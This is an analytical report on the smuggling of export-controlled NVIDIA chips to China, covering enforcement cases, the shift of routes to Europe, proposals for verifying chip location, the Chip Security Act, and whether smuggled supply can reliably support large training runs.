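Singapore has relied on its existing criminal law. Its government has said it has no legal duty to enforce another country's unilateral export controls, which helps explain why the Aperia charges concern lies to suppliers. If the money-laundering charges of November 2026 succeed, resellers in Singapore will be open to prosecution even when someone else signed the false declaration.

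Taiwan added Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC to its own list of restricted customers in June 2025. The listing does little to stop servers whose papers name a Japanese buyer, and in the Keelung case it was customs officers and prosecutors who stopped 56 of the 130 servers. An American officer posted to Taiwan could help them compare American and local records.

The biggest change for Thailand was Washington's new licence requirement. *Southeast Asia’s AI Data Centre Boom Faces Nvidia Supply Disruptions* (Thailand Business News, 2026) treats the controls as a new supply risk for data centres across the region.

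The United States is also putting pressure on foreign governments. In the November rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security warns that countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions, tighter chip licensing or a lower standing in the export-control system. Wen (2026) reports in *US chip curbs put South-east Asia's data centre ambitions to the test* that members of Congress want to add several export-control measures to the annual defence bill.

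### China's own customs

China's authorities could do more damage to the trade than any foreign government, because every smuggled chip has to cross their border. For years they mostly let restricted chips in if the importer paid the taxes. In October 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that China had sent teams of customs officers to major ports to check semiconductor shipments. The officers first looked for the models NVIDIA could legally sell to China, which regulators wanted companies to stop buying, and later for all advanced chips, including those smuggled in breach of American export rules.

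These checks don't seem to have caused a lasting shortage. About two months later, a B300 server in China still cost at most 1.4 times the American price. Prices didn't rise steeply until 2026. One report listed a customs freeze among the causes, but most accounts of that spring gave American enforcement as the main one.

Beijing's motives are mixed. It wants companies to buy from Huawei and other Chinese designers, yet public universities still buy restricted NVIDIA chips. Buyers therefore cannot be sure whether China will keep tolerating the trade.

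Chinese restrictions on legal imports have probably helped smugglers. According to TechSpot's *Nvidia chip smugglers are now buying in Europe* (2026), a congressional committee found that Washington had approved nearly 900,000 advanced NVIDIA and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, and that most never shipped.

### From first shipment to public charges

Three prosecuted schemes have dates that allow a rough comparison. For Singapore the starting date is the first purchase.

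| Scheme | First alleged shipment or purchase | First known intervention | Public charges | Start to charges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Florida | October 2024 | Law enforcement stopped two shipments (dates unknown) | November 2025 | 13 months |
| Supermicro | During 2024 | Supermicro's hold on Megaspeed, February 2025 | March 2026 | 15–26 months |
| Singapore (Aperia) | November 2023 | Arrests in February 2025, after an anonymous tip | February 2025 | 15 months |

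In the Florida case, all 400 A100s left within four months, according to Gerut, and the charges came ten months after the last ones left. In the Supermicro case, the first intervention was the company's hold on Megaspeed, which did not slow the trade. Two months after the hold, the defendants allegedly moved $510 million worth of servers through another customer. The Commerce Department inspected that customer's warehouse seven months later.

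Some delay is unavoidable. David Rybicki, a defence lawyer who specialises in export cases, told Gerut that most investigations take years to develop. Investigators may also have good reason to watch a scheme before making arrests, because an early arrest warns partners and customers they have not yet identified.

Slow enforcement still favours the smuggler, and the buyer even more. A broker can earn money for a year before anyone is charged, and other brokers can see that the trade is profitable. An American conviction does not bring back chips that are already in China. The buyer may lose a supplier and access to spare parts, but the servers it has already received keep running.

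Charges filed late can still hurt sellers who have not been caught. Traders and journalists linked the price rises of spring 2026 to the Supermicro indictment, although the servers in that case had left long before. Suppliers can also learn from an indictment what to look for, such as a leased warehouse full of servers not connected to power.

With the same delay between shipment and charges, prosecutions over chips shipped in January 2026 would appear between February 2027 and spring 2028. A lack of prosecutions over a new route as of December 2026 is therefore no evidence that the route is small.

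### The move to Europe

In December 2026, several people in the trade told the *Financial Times* that sellers were buying NVIDIA chips in Britain, France, Germany and Denmark and sending them through Hong Kong to the mainland. "Everyone is trying to get more supplies through Europe," one of them said. According to TechSpot's summary of the article, sellers began shifting purchases to Europe in late 2025 and have done so more in recent months.

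European distributors are easier for smugglers to approach because sales to local customers face fewer checks than sales to buyers in parts of Asia, according to Hindustan Times' *Smugglers reroute Nvidia chips to China through Europe amid US crackdown* (2026). Domestic sales in the United States also face fewer checks.

The first smugglers moved to Europe about a year before the American rule of November 2026, and before the Supermicro charges, so the rule alone does not explain the shift. By the time they moved, NVIDIA had cut off Megaspeed, Malaysia had introduced its permit and Chinese customs had begun their checks. Any of these could have prompted a seller to look for a second source. The later pressure on Southeast Asia probably explains why more followed.

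Europe is a poorer route than Southeast Asia. Southeast Asian intermediaries could ship large training servers, but the European route mostly carries individual chips, which buyers must build into working systems after they arrive. People in the trade also describe it as smaller and less reliable. It suits buyers who want plug-in cards or parts for repairs better than those who want a rack of B300s.

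The authorities have also barely begun to close this route. Britain and France declined to comment on the report. German customs said they were monitoring cross-border trade, and Denmark said it closely monitored compliance. Ticinonews' *Chip Nvidia, il contrabbando verso la Cina passerebbe dall'Europa* (2026) cites experts who say the practice may also break European laws, such as those against customs fraud. If it does, European prosecutors would have their own grounds for a case, as prosecutors in Singapore did with deceit.

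The commerce secretary can add countries to the five that need a licence. But a licence requirement for Germany or Britain would burden close allies and their data centres, and smugglers could again shift to other countries. C4ADS found that Chinese buyers have repeatedly adapted by exploiting gaps in coordination and enforcement between countries.

### Less smuggling, or the same amount elsewhere?

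Prices suggest that the new routes have not fully replaced the old ones, but they are not conclusive, because the limits on remote access and the missing H200s raised demand in the same months. One data-centre executive also said that NVIDIA had told Chinese customers it was unlikely to ship the RTX Pro 5500, a legal card for which they had placed about two million orders.

Comparing prices across products gives a little evidence about which routes enforcement has closed. Chip sellers say the price of an RTX 5090, a gaming card that fits in a suitcase, rose 150% in five months, from 20,000 to 50,000 yuan. The price of a B300 server rose about 155% between June and early November. If enforcement had blocked only large servers while single cards flowed freely through Europe, card prices should have risen much less. The similar increases suggest either a shortage on every route or a surge in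 demand for any NVIDIA hardware.

Trade statistics would be a better test. The gap between Chinese and Malaysian records of server shipments should shrink in the 2026 figures whether the trade has only moved or the total has fallen, but only a move should open matching gaps for Hong Kong and European countries. Analysts would have to include chips and computer parts as well as servers, or a switch to loose chips would look like a decline.

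Serial numbers could provide a second check. Tracing a sample of machines found in China to their manufacture dates and first buyers would show how many 2026 models are arriving and from where. If newer models stopped arriving, repair shops would notice later, when the hardware they receive stopped getting newer.

On balance, the evidence so far suggests that the supply of complete servers really fell in the second half of 2026. Shenzhen resellers had sold out of B300s by December, and people who use the European route say it is worse than the one it replaced. But both groups profit when customers believe chips are scarce, and the November report of up to 1.5 million GPUs tracked to China is evidence against a fall.

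## Checking where a chip is after it is sold

Export controls assume that somebody can tell where a product is after the sale. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of 20 technical ways to oversee AI chips, points out that the controls provide no way to do this. For example, nothing in the rules alerted Gigabyte when the rack it had sent to Malaysia moved on to Shanghai. Sellers rely on buyers' declarations, which can be false, and BIS inspects too few shipments to check many of them. Location verification, which uses technical methods to confirm which country or area a chip is in, would provide evidence that does not depend on declarations or inspections.

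### Measuring distance by delay

Rajaraman and colleagues describe checks based on delay as the state of the art. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and returns the result. The signature shows which chip replied, and the random number shows that the reply is not a recording of an old one. The server also measures how long the exchange takes.

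Light covers about 200 km of optical fibre in a millisecond. Suppose the reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the challenge went out. Even if the chip answered instantly, the signal had only 5 milliseconds for each direction:

5 milliseconds × 200 km per millisecond = 1,000 km

The chip is therefore within about 1,000 km of the server. Radio signals travel faster, at about 300 km per millisecond, so a cautious inspector would allow for 1,500 km. That is precise enough in some places. For example, a 1,500 km circle around Singapore includes all of peninsular Malaysia but no part of mainland China. A reply from Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, would take at least 17 milliseconds by any route.

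A fast reply proves that the chip is near, but routers, indirect cables and a busy computer can all delay the reply, so a nearby chip may also seem far away. The time limit has to allow for these delays, and each extra millisecond adds about 100 km to the circle's radius. Taiwan is a much harder case than Singapore, because the Chinese coast is less than 200 km from Taipei. A server in Taipei would need a reply within about 2 milliseconds to rule out the mainland. Using several servers narrows down the location, because the chip has to be inside all of their circles.

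A successful check shows the area a chip is in, not its address, and the result is reliable only if the secret key has never left the chip. The check does not identify the user, so a server in Malaysia passes whether its owner rents it to a local bank or to a Chinese AI laboratory. A chip that is switched off cannot reply, so the check cannot distinguish new servers in a warehouse from servers that have disappeared. Somebody has to decide how long a chip may go without replying before an inspector visits.

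### The 5G proposal

In November 2026 Rajaraman and colleagues, engineers at Texas A&M University, proposed a way to reduce the slack in the time limit. Over an ordinary connection, the reply is delayed unpredictably as it passes through the owner's operating system, a network card and the internet. Their design puts a 5G radio, an encryption unit and a lock in the same package as the GPU, so the reply goes straight from the chip to a mobile base station. Each approved data centre would have a private 5G cell, run by a licensed carrier and not by the owner of the chips.

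The verifier sends its challenges at random moments. The chip's encrypted reply includes the identity of the cell it is using, which the verifier compares with the carrier's records. If the two match and the reply is fast enough, the chip receives a lease, a signed permission to keep computing for a limited time. When the lease runs out, the chip stops until it passes another check.

An earlier design, which sent its signals over power lines, permanently erased a chip's key after a failed check. That is too harsh, because any useful time limit will sometimes reject an honest chip. Rajaraman and colleagues set the limit so that 999 out of 1,000 honest replies pass, which gives an honest chip about a 63% chance of failing at least once in 1,000 checks. When they applied the earlier design's rule to their simulated results, it disabled 11 of 20 honest chips. With leases, no honest chip stopped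 for more than one check. A chip comes under suspicion only when it has missed at least 9 of its last 1,000 checks.

All the tests simulated a single chip, 300 metres from its base station, with no other traffic. On ordinary 5G, the chip may wait up to 10 milliseconds for its turn to send, which can hide the delay caused by extra distance. The verifier rejected only 0.4% of replies that had travelled an extra 1,000 km each way. 5G also offers a faster service, intended for uses such as remote surgery and factory control, which gave the chip a turn every 1.25 milliseconds in the simulation. With this service, the verifier rejected 27% of replies at 150 km of extra distance, 99% at 250 km and all at 300 km or more. Repeated checks exposed all 20 simulated chips at 100 km.

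On these figures, the system could easily tell Malaysia from China, and probably Taiwan from China. A real network might do better or worse, because the simulator lacks two features of the fast service that would shorten the delay but also leaves out the crowding and obstacles that would lengthen it. Rajaraman and colleagues did not simulate a cell serving thousands of chips or the comparison with the carrier's records. The carrier's choice of one radio setting can raise the extra distance that could go unnoticed from an estimated 165 km to 973 km.

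Public networks rarely offer the fast service, though a data centre could pay for a private cell. The new chip package is a bigger obstacle. Ansari cites an estimate that enforcement hardware would take leading chip companies 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to become widespread. If they started now, it would be widespread between 2032 and 2034.

### NVIDIA's own software

NVIDIA already has a simpler tool, Fleet Intelligence, which it announced in December 2025. The software lets customers monitor their chips across several data centres and could indicate which country the chips are in. NVIDIA confirmed this to Reuters but would not say whether the software could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review.

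The software is voluntary. Rajaraman and colleagues note that it runs under the control of the data centre's operator, so its reports are only as reliable as the operator. It is more useful for clearing an honest company than for catching a dishonest one. For example, a cloud company with 50,000 GPUs unaccounted for could use it to show that they were running in Malaysia. Suppliers could also require the reports for further sales, and treat missing reports like a refused inspection.

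### Where the Chip Security Act stands

The Chip Security Act would make some form of checking compulsory. The House Committee on Foreign Affairs approved the bill on 26 March 2026 and sent it to the full House, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026). The vote was 42 to 0, according to *Chip Security Act*, a page on wtfvote.us that tracks the bill. Some accounts wrongly say that Congress approved it that month.

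In July, congressional leaders planned to add the Chip Security Act and two other export-control bills to the Senate's version of the annual defence bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee and the last lawmaker whose approval they needed, agreed on 3 December (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). A senior House Republican released the defence bill's text five days later. It includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips, and the House could vote on it within days (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*). The bill takes language from the Chip Security Act (Hindustan Times, 2026, *New defence bill pushed in US with fresh China chip restrictions*). As of 9 December 2026, none of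 these measures had become law.

The committee's version is also less specific than the "location verification" its supporters describe. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the main passage, which would give the commerce secretary a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips that go abroad. The mechanism would have to allow reliable checks for illegal diversion, as far as practicable, using techniques that are feasible on the day of enactment. The feasibility condition would exclude the 5G design for now.

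The commerce secretary could choose among several mechanisms. The Congressional Budget Office lists on-site audits, legal attestations and location trackers as possibilities. The strictest option would require a GPU to signal its location when it comes online, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). An attestation would only add another written declaration. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that the text asks for "periodic" audits and says they should be random or at very short notice. The Supermicro case supports this objection, since the defendants allegedly had time to prepare a warehouse before the inspectors came.

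The budget office expects BIS to need ten more employees, at a cost of $12 million up to 2031. That is cheap compared with the trade it is meant to stop, but the estimate covers only the agency's work, not the cost of adding trackers to chips.

### Objections and replies

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include NVIDIA and AMD, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, told MIT Technology Review that NVIDIA's reaction in private technical discussions was "yeah, of course we can do this". This rests on Foster's word, because NVIDIA put nothing in writing and did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm. Still, Fleet Intelligence suggests that NVIDIA can at least locate the chips of a customer who cooperates.

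Another worry is that any function that lets an outsider contact a chip may contain a security flaw that attackers can use. The possible harm depends on the function. A delay check only has to return a signed number. A lock is more dangerous because, in the 5G design, the chips stop computing when challenges stop arriving, so a fault at the carrier could halt a legitimate data centre. Critics also worry about hardware tampering. Ansari replies that the hardware does not have to be tamper-proof as long as tampering leaves evidence, which is the standard nuclear inspectors use.

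Privacy is a weaker objection to delay checks than to most kinds of tracking. A check reveals which chip replied and roughly how far it is from the server, but nothing about the data or the model on it. It places the chip within a circle at least 1,000 km wide, which is less precise than the delivery address the supplier already has. But frequent checks would record when a customer's chips are running, which some companies would want to keep from NVIDIA or the US government.

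Chinese officials have treated location tracking as a threat since before these chips had it. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA over alleged backdoors in the H20, citing calls in Congress for location tracking. NVIDIA denied that its chips had backdoors. Chinese buyers' trust matters for H200s and other products that NVIDIA hopes to sell in China lawfully, though not for the B300, which they are not allowed to have. Buyers in other countries may not want American controls on their hardware either.

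This is one reason the industry fears lost exports. Three companies that develop location technology, GeoComply, Multibeam and Fortaegis, argued in a letter to Congress that better verification would instead raise sales and speed up export approvals. NBC reported the letter, and Sputnik's Chinese service summarised it in June 2026. The companies acknowledged that they would benefit, so both sides have money at stake. Their argument has become more plausible since November, when chips for Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries began to need a licence. If BIS could confirm where a customer's earlier chips were, it would have a better reason to approve the next order.

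### What would change for smugglers

The effect of a location check depends on whether it only reports where a chip is or can also stop the chip from working. The table assumes that both kinds work as designed.

| Situation | Check that only reports | Check with a lock on the chip |
|---|---|---|
| A new server goes to China | No valid reply from the approved country; the supplier can stop further orders | The chips do not run |
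| A server is installed abroad, then moved to China | Valid replies stop | The chips stop when their lease runs out |
| Servers stay in a warehouse abroad | No reply; an inspector has to visit | No reply; an inspector has to visit |
| A Chinese company rents a server abroad | The server passes | The server passes |
| A chip without the mechanism is already in China | No effect | No effect |

A check that only reports a chip's location would mainly disrupt repeat purchases. Replicas in a warehouse cannot sign a challenge with the keys of the missing GPUs, so a company like Company-1 in the Supermicro case would have trouble explaining why thousands of chips had not responded. If its alleged purchases of $2.5 billion over two years had been steady and missed checks had ended them after three months, it would have received only about $310 million worth of servers. But a monthly check might have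 come too late to stop any of the $510 million worth that allegedly went to China in about three weeks.

The Chinese buyer of such a server would still have a working machine. With a lock, a B300 would stop computing after a few days in Shenzhen and be worth little more than its parts. Buyers would then have a reason not to pay in advance, so small intermediaries would find it harder to finance their purchases.

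Neither kind would do much about the roughly 466,000 chips that Epoch AI estimates had already reached China by the end of 2025. NVIDIA can already verify which firmware Hopper and Blackwell GPUs are running, so a software update might add a delay check to chips with honest owners. But owners in China have no reason to install it, and NVIDIA does not support their machines. A rule for new exports could also make the chips already in China more valuable. If the defence bill passed this month with the committee's one-year deadline, the requirement might not take effect until December 2027, and dealers would have a year's notice that chips that don't meet it would become scarcer.

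## Whether smuggled chips can support a planned training cluster

A developer planning to train a large AI model has to set the cluster's size and start date months ahead, because the building, the power supply and the engineers all depend on them. Smuggled chips can support such a plan only if enough arrive by that date and keep working. National totals are little help in judging this, because China could receive hundreds of thousands of smuggled chips in a year while many buyers failed to get what they had ordered.

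### Six tests of a reliable supply

For a training plan, a supply is reliable if it passes the six tests in the table.

| Test | What the buyer needs | What the gray market has offered |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Enough chips for the whole run | Single orders of 2,400 H100s; allegedly about 16,000 GPUs in three weeks through one scheme |
| Delivery date | All the chips before the run starts | Contracts promising delivery in 4 to 8 weeks, with a 5% penalty for lateness |
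| Price | A price close to the one in the budget | B300 servers at $0.8–1.0 million in April 2026 and $3 million in December |
| Uniform hardware | One model of chip in one kind of server | Large lots of identical servers, but older models as replacements when stock runs out |
| Networking and support | Fast links between servers, current firmware and help with faults | Independent repair shops and no help from NVIDIA |
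| Continued use | Chips that run for as long as the plan assumes | A100s that still work and sell after five years |

If the results of the six tests were independent, a supply with a 90% chance of passing each one would have only a 53% chance of passing them all. Buyers can sometimes pay the spot price to avoid waiting for a batch, or wait and pay less. A developer with a fixed budget and a fixed date can do neither. If it had budgeted at April's prices, by 10 October it could have bought at most about two-fifths of its planned B300 servers.

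### What a large training run needs

In a large training run, the chips have to combine their results before starting the next step, so the faster chips have to wait for the slowest. Suppose a cluster has 8,000 H100s and 8,000 B300s, with a combined computing power of 28,000 H100e. If every chip gets an equal share of the work, the B300s are idle much of the time, and the cluster performs like 16,000 H100s. Engineers can give the faster chips more work, but they have to write and tune software for machines that also differ in memory and connections.

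The chips also need a fast network. *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) examines the published training script for Hunyuan-Large, a model from the Chinese company Tencent. The script was written for servers with eight GPUs each and let GPUs in different servers exchange data directly over several links of InfiniBand, a fast type of network common in data centres. A buyer who wants to copy this setup needs switches, cables and network adapters as well as servers.

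*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese developer DeepSeek's technical report on its V4 models, gives a rule for how fast the network between chips has to be. V4 is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each piece of text to a few specialised parts of the model that may sit on different chips. For the larger version, V4-Pro, the chips can exchange this data without slowing down if they perform no more than 6,144 operations for each byte they can send, so one gigabyte per second of network speed is enough for about 6.1 trillion operations per second.

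At full speed, an H20 would need about 48 gigabytes per second, which an ordinary 400-gigabit network adapter can carry. A B200 would need over 700, and even at a third of its full speed it would need more than twice what the fastest common adapters provide. NVIDIA's dedicated links are fast enough, but they join only the eight GPUs in a server or the 72 in a rack. The rule covers just one kind of traffic, and V4's software is designed to need less bandwidth. But the rule still explains why the newest chips lose more of their value than older ones when they arrive without suitable connections.

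Large clusters also break down often. Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on up to 16,384 H100s. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. Meta attributed 148 of them to faulty GPUs and 72 to the GPUs' memory. Training still ran more than 90% of the time, because the software saved its progress frequently and usually restarted automatically.

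At that rate, a cluster of 16,000 GPUs would have about four GPU or memory faults a day. If every fault took an eight-GPU server out of service for two weeks, about 56 servers would be out at any time. With six-week repairs, about 170 would be. These figures are high because many faults need only a restart, but B300s may fail more often than H100s, which are older and better understood. Shenzhen's repair trade could handle about 120 faults a month, since one firm alone was handling up to 500 GPUs a month. The owner would still need spare servers of the same model.

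Inference, or answering users' questions, is much easier to do with small mixed lots. Each server or small group of servers can hold its own copy of a finished model and work independently of the rest. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, most of them stored in half a byte each, so a copy takes up at least 800 gigabytes. That fits on one B300 or H200 server, but would take two H100 servers. An owner with all three kinds can run copies on all of them and send more users to the faster machines. If a delivery fails, the company serves fewer people that month, but its existing servers can keep running. The 56 restricted chips that C4ADS traced to universities would fill only seven servers, which is enough to run a large model but far too few to train one.

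### An illustrative plan for 16,000 GPUs

Suppose a developer needs 2,000 eight-GPU servers, or 16,000 GPUs, by a certain date. The servers travel in 40 consignments of 50, and each consignment independently has an 85% chance of arriving on time. The 85% is an assumption, since nobody has measured the real rate. If the developer orders no spares, all 40 consignments must arrive on time, and the chance of that is 0.85^40, or about 0.15%.

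Ordering more helps a great deal if the consignments succeed or fail independently. Ordering 52 gives a 96% chance that at least 40 arrive, and ordering 53 gives 98%. The results are very different in the lower part of the table, where consignments fail only if the company delivering them closes, and each company has a 15% chance of closing before it delivers anything.

| How the consignments travel | Number ordered | Chance that at least 40 arrive |
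|---|---|---|
| Independently | 40 | 0.15% |
| Independently | 47 | 59% |
| Independently | 50 | 88% |
| Independently | 52 | 96% |
| Independently | 53 | 98% |
| In equal shares through ten companies | 60 | 95% |
| In equal shares through three companies | 60 | 94% |
| In equal shares through two companies | 80 | 98% |
| Through one company | 40 or more | 85% |

A developer that relies on a single company has only an 85% chance of getting the chips it needs, even if it orders a thousand consignments. Adding a second company that can fill the whole order raises this to 98%, but the developer then has to order twice what it needs. A single event could still stop both companies, such as NVIDIA's suspension of server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries in November 2026. If there were also a 10% chance of a new rule that blocked every route, the 98% would fall to 88%.

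At the September 2026 contract price of about $1.5 million a server, the 40 consignments cost $3 billion and 12 extra ones add $900 million. On average 44 of the 52 arrive, and the developer can recover some of the money by reselling the surplus. Its loss on the other eight depends on how much it paid in advance and whether the seller refunds it.

The 85% arrival rate may be too high. In the Taiwanese case, 74 of 130 servers (57%) allegedly reached China. At that rate, the developer would need to order about 83 consignments for a 95% chance of receiving enough, if losses were independent. But those servers belonged to one scheme, so their losses were linked, and smuggling schemes that are prosecuted probably fail more often than the trade as a whole.

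The model also understates the buyer's chances in other ways. Receiving 39 of the 40 consignments counts as a failure, although a cluster that is 2.5% too small can do the same work in slightly more time. A developer willing to accept 36 consignments needs to order only 47 to have a 96% chance of receiving enough, though its training run would take about 11% longer. Also, a company that closes has usually delivered something first.

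A company is also less likely to close during a shorter delivery period. If it has a 15% chance of closing over six months and the risk is constant, its chance of closing in any three weeks is about 2%. The alleged Supermicro rush of spring 2025 moved about as many GPUs in roughly three weeks as this whole plan requires. If the allegation is true, one channel left open for three weeks could have filled the entire order.

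### The case for fragility

The argument that smuggled supply is too fragile for a planned cluster has five premises:

1. The volume of smuggled chips is unpredictable.
2. Losses are linked, because many shipments depend on the same companies and routes.
3. Training needs thousands of chips by a certain date.
4. The buyer gets no support from NVIDIA.
5. Other sources cannot fill a gap quickly.

If all five hold, a developer that relies on smuggled chips will probably reach its planned start date with an incomplete cluster and no quick way to complete it.

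The price rises and sold-out models of 2026 are better evidence for the claim about volumes than the width of Epoch AI's estimate, whose upper limit is more than five times its lower one. That range reflects outsiders' uncertainty, and a buyer with a good broker may know much more. The growth of the trade is evidence against the claim, since Epoch AI's median estimate tripled from 2024 to 2025. Epoch AI attributes part of the increase to changes in the export controls that made smuggling more rewarding, and thinks the disruption of several large operations may since have reduced the flow. A growing trade improves a buyer's chances on average but doesn't guarantee delivery in any particular month.

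The evidence for linked losses is stronger. Supermicro and Megaspeed account for 89% of the volume on Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions, although the list probably over-represents large schemes. Routes do reopen. Megaspeed was importing NVIDIA's newest chips five months after NVIDIA cut it off. A buyer building up a stock can tolerate such a gap, but it is long for a developer with a fixed start date, whose training run may take only two or three months.

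A shortage of chips usually delays a training run, and how much the delay matters depends on how close the developer's competitors are. According to Allen, DeepSeek reported using 2,788,000 GPU-hours to train V3, the predecessor of V4. That is 57 days on the 2,048 H800s it said it had. With half as many chips, the run would have taken about 113 days, provided that the model still fitted in their memory. In its V4 report, DeepSeek estimates that V4 trails the leading American models by about three to six months. If the gap is three months, waiting another three for servers could double it.

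Developers can avoid the deadline by collecting chips first and then setting a date for the training run. Chips already delivered keep working even if the smuggling route closes, and the developer can use them to serve users until the cluster is complete. DeepSeek benefited from a lawful version of this strategy, since High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind it, acquired 10,000 NVIDIA GPUs in 2021, before the controls. Stockpiling smuggled chips is harder because it ties up billions of dollars in equipment that may become outdated, and a buyer who collects over a year may end up with several chip models.

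Repair shops cannot make up for the lack of support. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Worked to ‘Co-Design’ DeepSeek Model, US Lawmaker Says* (2026) describes a letter from John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China. Citing company records, Moolenaar wrote that NVIDIA had helped DeepSeek adapt its algorithms and software to the H800, a chip NVIDIA had designed for lawful sale to China. An owner of smuggled B300s cannot expect such help, though the best developers may not need much of it. DeepSeek writes much of its own low-level software and has published a program that overlaps computing with communication. Its engineers tested the method on NVIDIA and Huawei chips and found that it made inference 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as strong conventional software did. A university or small company with the same servers would have nobody to do this work.

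### Could other chips or better software fill the gap?

DeepSeek's statements support the claim that substitutes are slow to arrive. When it released a preview of V4 in April 2026, it said it could serve only a limited volume of requests until Huawei's new Ascend 950 systems shipped in large numbers in the second half of the year, according to the South China Morning Post. The Daily Star's *DeepSeek previews new V4 model, runs on Huawei chips* reports that V4-Pro cost up to 12 times as much as the smaller V4-Flash because of "constraints in high-end compute capacity". American policy creates demand for Huawei's chips, but the trade publication Capacity points out that American limits on chipmaking equipment also hold back Huawei's production.

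These constraints affected inference, the workload that least needs large clusters of matched chips. Even if DeepSeek did obtain the chips to train V4, it did not have enough to offer the larger version at a low price.

Chinese chips have made slower progress in training. CNAS found that of 22 notable models developed entirely in China by 2025 with known training hardware, only two had used Chinese chips. *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Wu, Denain and Ho, 2026) concludes that Chinese companies often use domestic chips for inference but rarely for the first and longest stage of training a large model. Its example of a model trained wholly on domestic chips, Z.ai's image generator GLM-Image, has only 16 billion parameters. A larger exception is LongCat-2.0, which the delivery company Meituan says it trained entirely on specialised AI chips other than GPUs.

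*Whack-a-Chip* is the best-known argument that software can make up for weaker hardware. Gupta and colleagues found from Tencent's own documentation that it had trained Hunyuan-Large on H20s, which were legal at the time. From the training code, they could confirm at least that the chips were NVIDIA data-centre GPUs from 2020 or later, because the code used NVIDIA's communication library, a number format that older chips lack and direct transfers between servers. Tencent spread the model over many chips, did much of the arithmetic in 16 bits instead of 32, and used a mixture-of-experts design that activates only part of the model at a time. The paper concludes that better software can easily overcome controls based on hardware thresholds.

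That conclusion goes further than the evidence. Gupta and colleagues put the H20's performance at three-quarters of the H100's, but it is about a seventh in dense 8-bit arithmetic, which matters most in training. We also can't tell from one successful model how much sooner Tencent would have finished on better chips. And the H20 was still an NVIDIA product, and both Washington and Beijing have since restricted it.

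The paper's main point nevertheless weakens the argument that a training plan relying on smuggled chips is fragile. A B300 does as much 8-bit arithmetic as about 17 H20s, so a run that takes 2,500 B300s would need about 42,000 H20s, less than 3% of the roughly 1.5 million that China lawfully bought. A large company could in principle gather that many if smuggled servers failed to arrive. However, the H20 cluster would need a much bigger network, and at Meta's failure rate the run would stop about every 70 minutes. Most H20s are probably also busy serving users.

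Fortune (2026) argues that chip scarcity has pushed Chinese developers towards more efficient models. Allen accepts that DeepSeek's efficiency is some evidence of the limits of export controls, but rejects the claim that it makes large numbers of advanced chips unnecessary. The two views are compatible, because a developer that learns to do more with each chip also gains more from better ones. According to The Decoder, Blackwell chips have circuits that speed up sparse attention, a technique DeepSeek uses to reduce the computation needed for long texts. DeepSeek's use of sparse attention may therefore have made Blackwells more attractive to it.

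### What DeepSeek is alleged to have done

In December 2025 The Information reported that DeepSeek was developing its next major model on several thousand smuggled Blackwell chips, citing six people with knowledge of the matter. The sources said the servers first went to data centres in countries allowed to buy them, where workers took the servers apart and sent the parts to China. According to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025), companies that develop server equipment had inspected the installations before this happened. If so, the inspectors saw real, working machines, and the check failed because nobody inspected the sites again.

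A senior Trump administration official repeated the main allegation in February 2026, saying that DeepSeek had trained the model on Blackwells and that the chips were probably together at its data centre in Inner Mongolia (Reuters, *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*, 2026). The official would not explain how the government knew this or how DeepSeek had obtained the chips. DeepSeek did not respond to Reuters, and NVIDIA, which had called the December report "far-fetched", declined to comment.

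DeepSeek did not say in April whether it had used NVIDIA chips for V4. Huawei said its chips were used for part of V4-Flash's training. Wu and colleagues found a DeepSeek advertisement for a job at a data centre in Inner Mongolia. This is consistent with the official's account, but DeepSeek would also need staff for a data centre that used only lawful chips.

The US government has taken little visible action over the allegation. Collins (2026) reports in *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China's military and intelligence* that Washington considered restricting sales to DeepSeek over a separate allegation, that it helped China's military and intelligence services. According to Collins, the White House held back to avoid raising tensions with Beijing.

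If the allegation is true, DeepSeek obtained enough chips to train a leading model, and they worked together well enough to do it. The case is weaker evidence about whether smuggled chips arrive on time. In February Reuters expected the model as soon as the following week, but DeepSeek released it two months later. Late chips could have caused the delay, but so could many ordinary problems in developing a model.

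### What the models' own numbers show

The official expected DeepSeek to remove technical signs that it had used American chips. Seven months after the model's release, an outside group, Unemployment Labs, reported finding such signs in *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* (2026). The group examined the weights, the billions of numbers that make up a trained model, which DeepSeek and several other Chinese companies publish. A developer fills a new model with random numbers before training it, and traces of those numbers remain in the weights. The pattern of the random numbers depends partly on how many processor cores the chip has, so researchers can search for the hardware that reproduces it.

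Six models from four companies matched Blackwell chips. V4-Flash matched the B200 or B300, while V4-Pro matched the GB200 or GB300, which come mostly in racks of 72. The method gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware. With about 6 trillion combinations to search, the best accidental match should be about 8 standard deviations above ordinary variation, but the best matches for the six models were 49 to 1,385 standard deviations above it.

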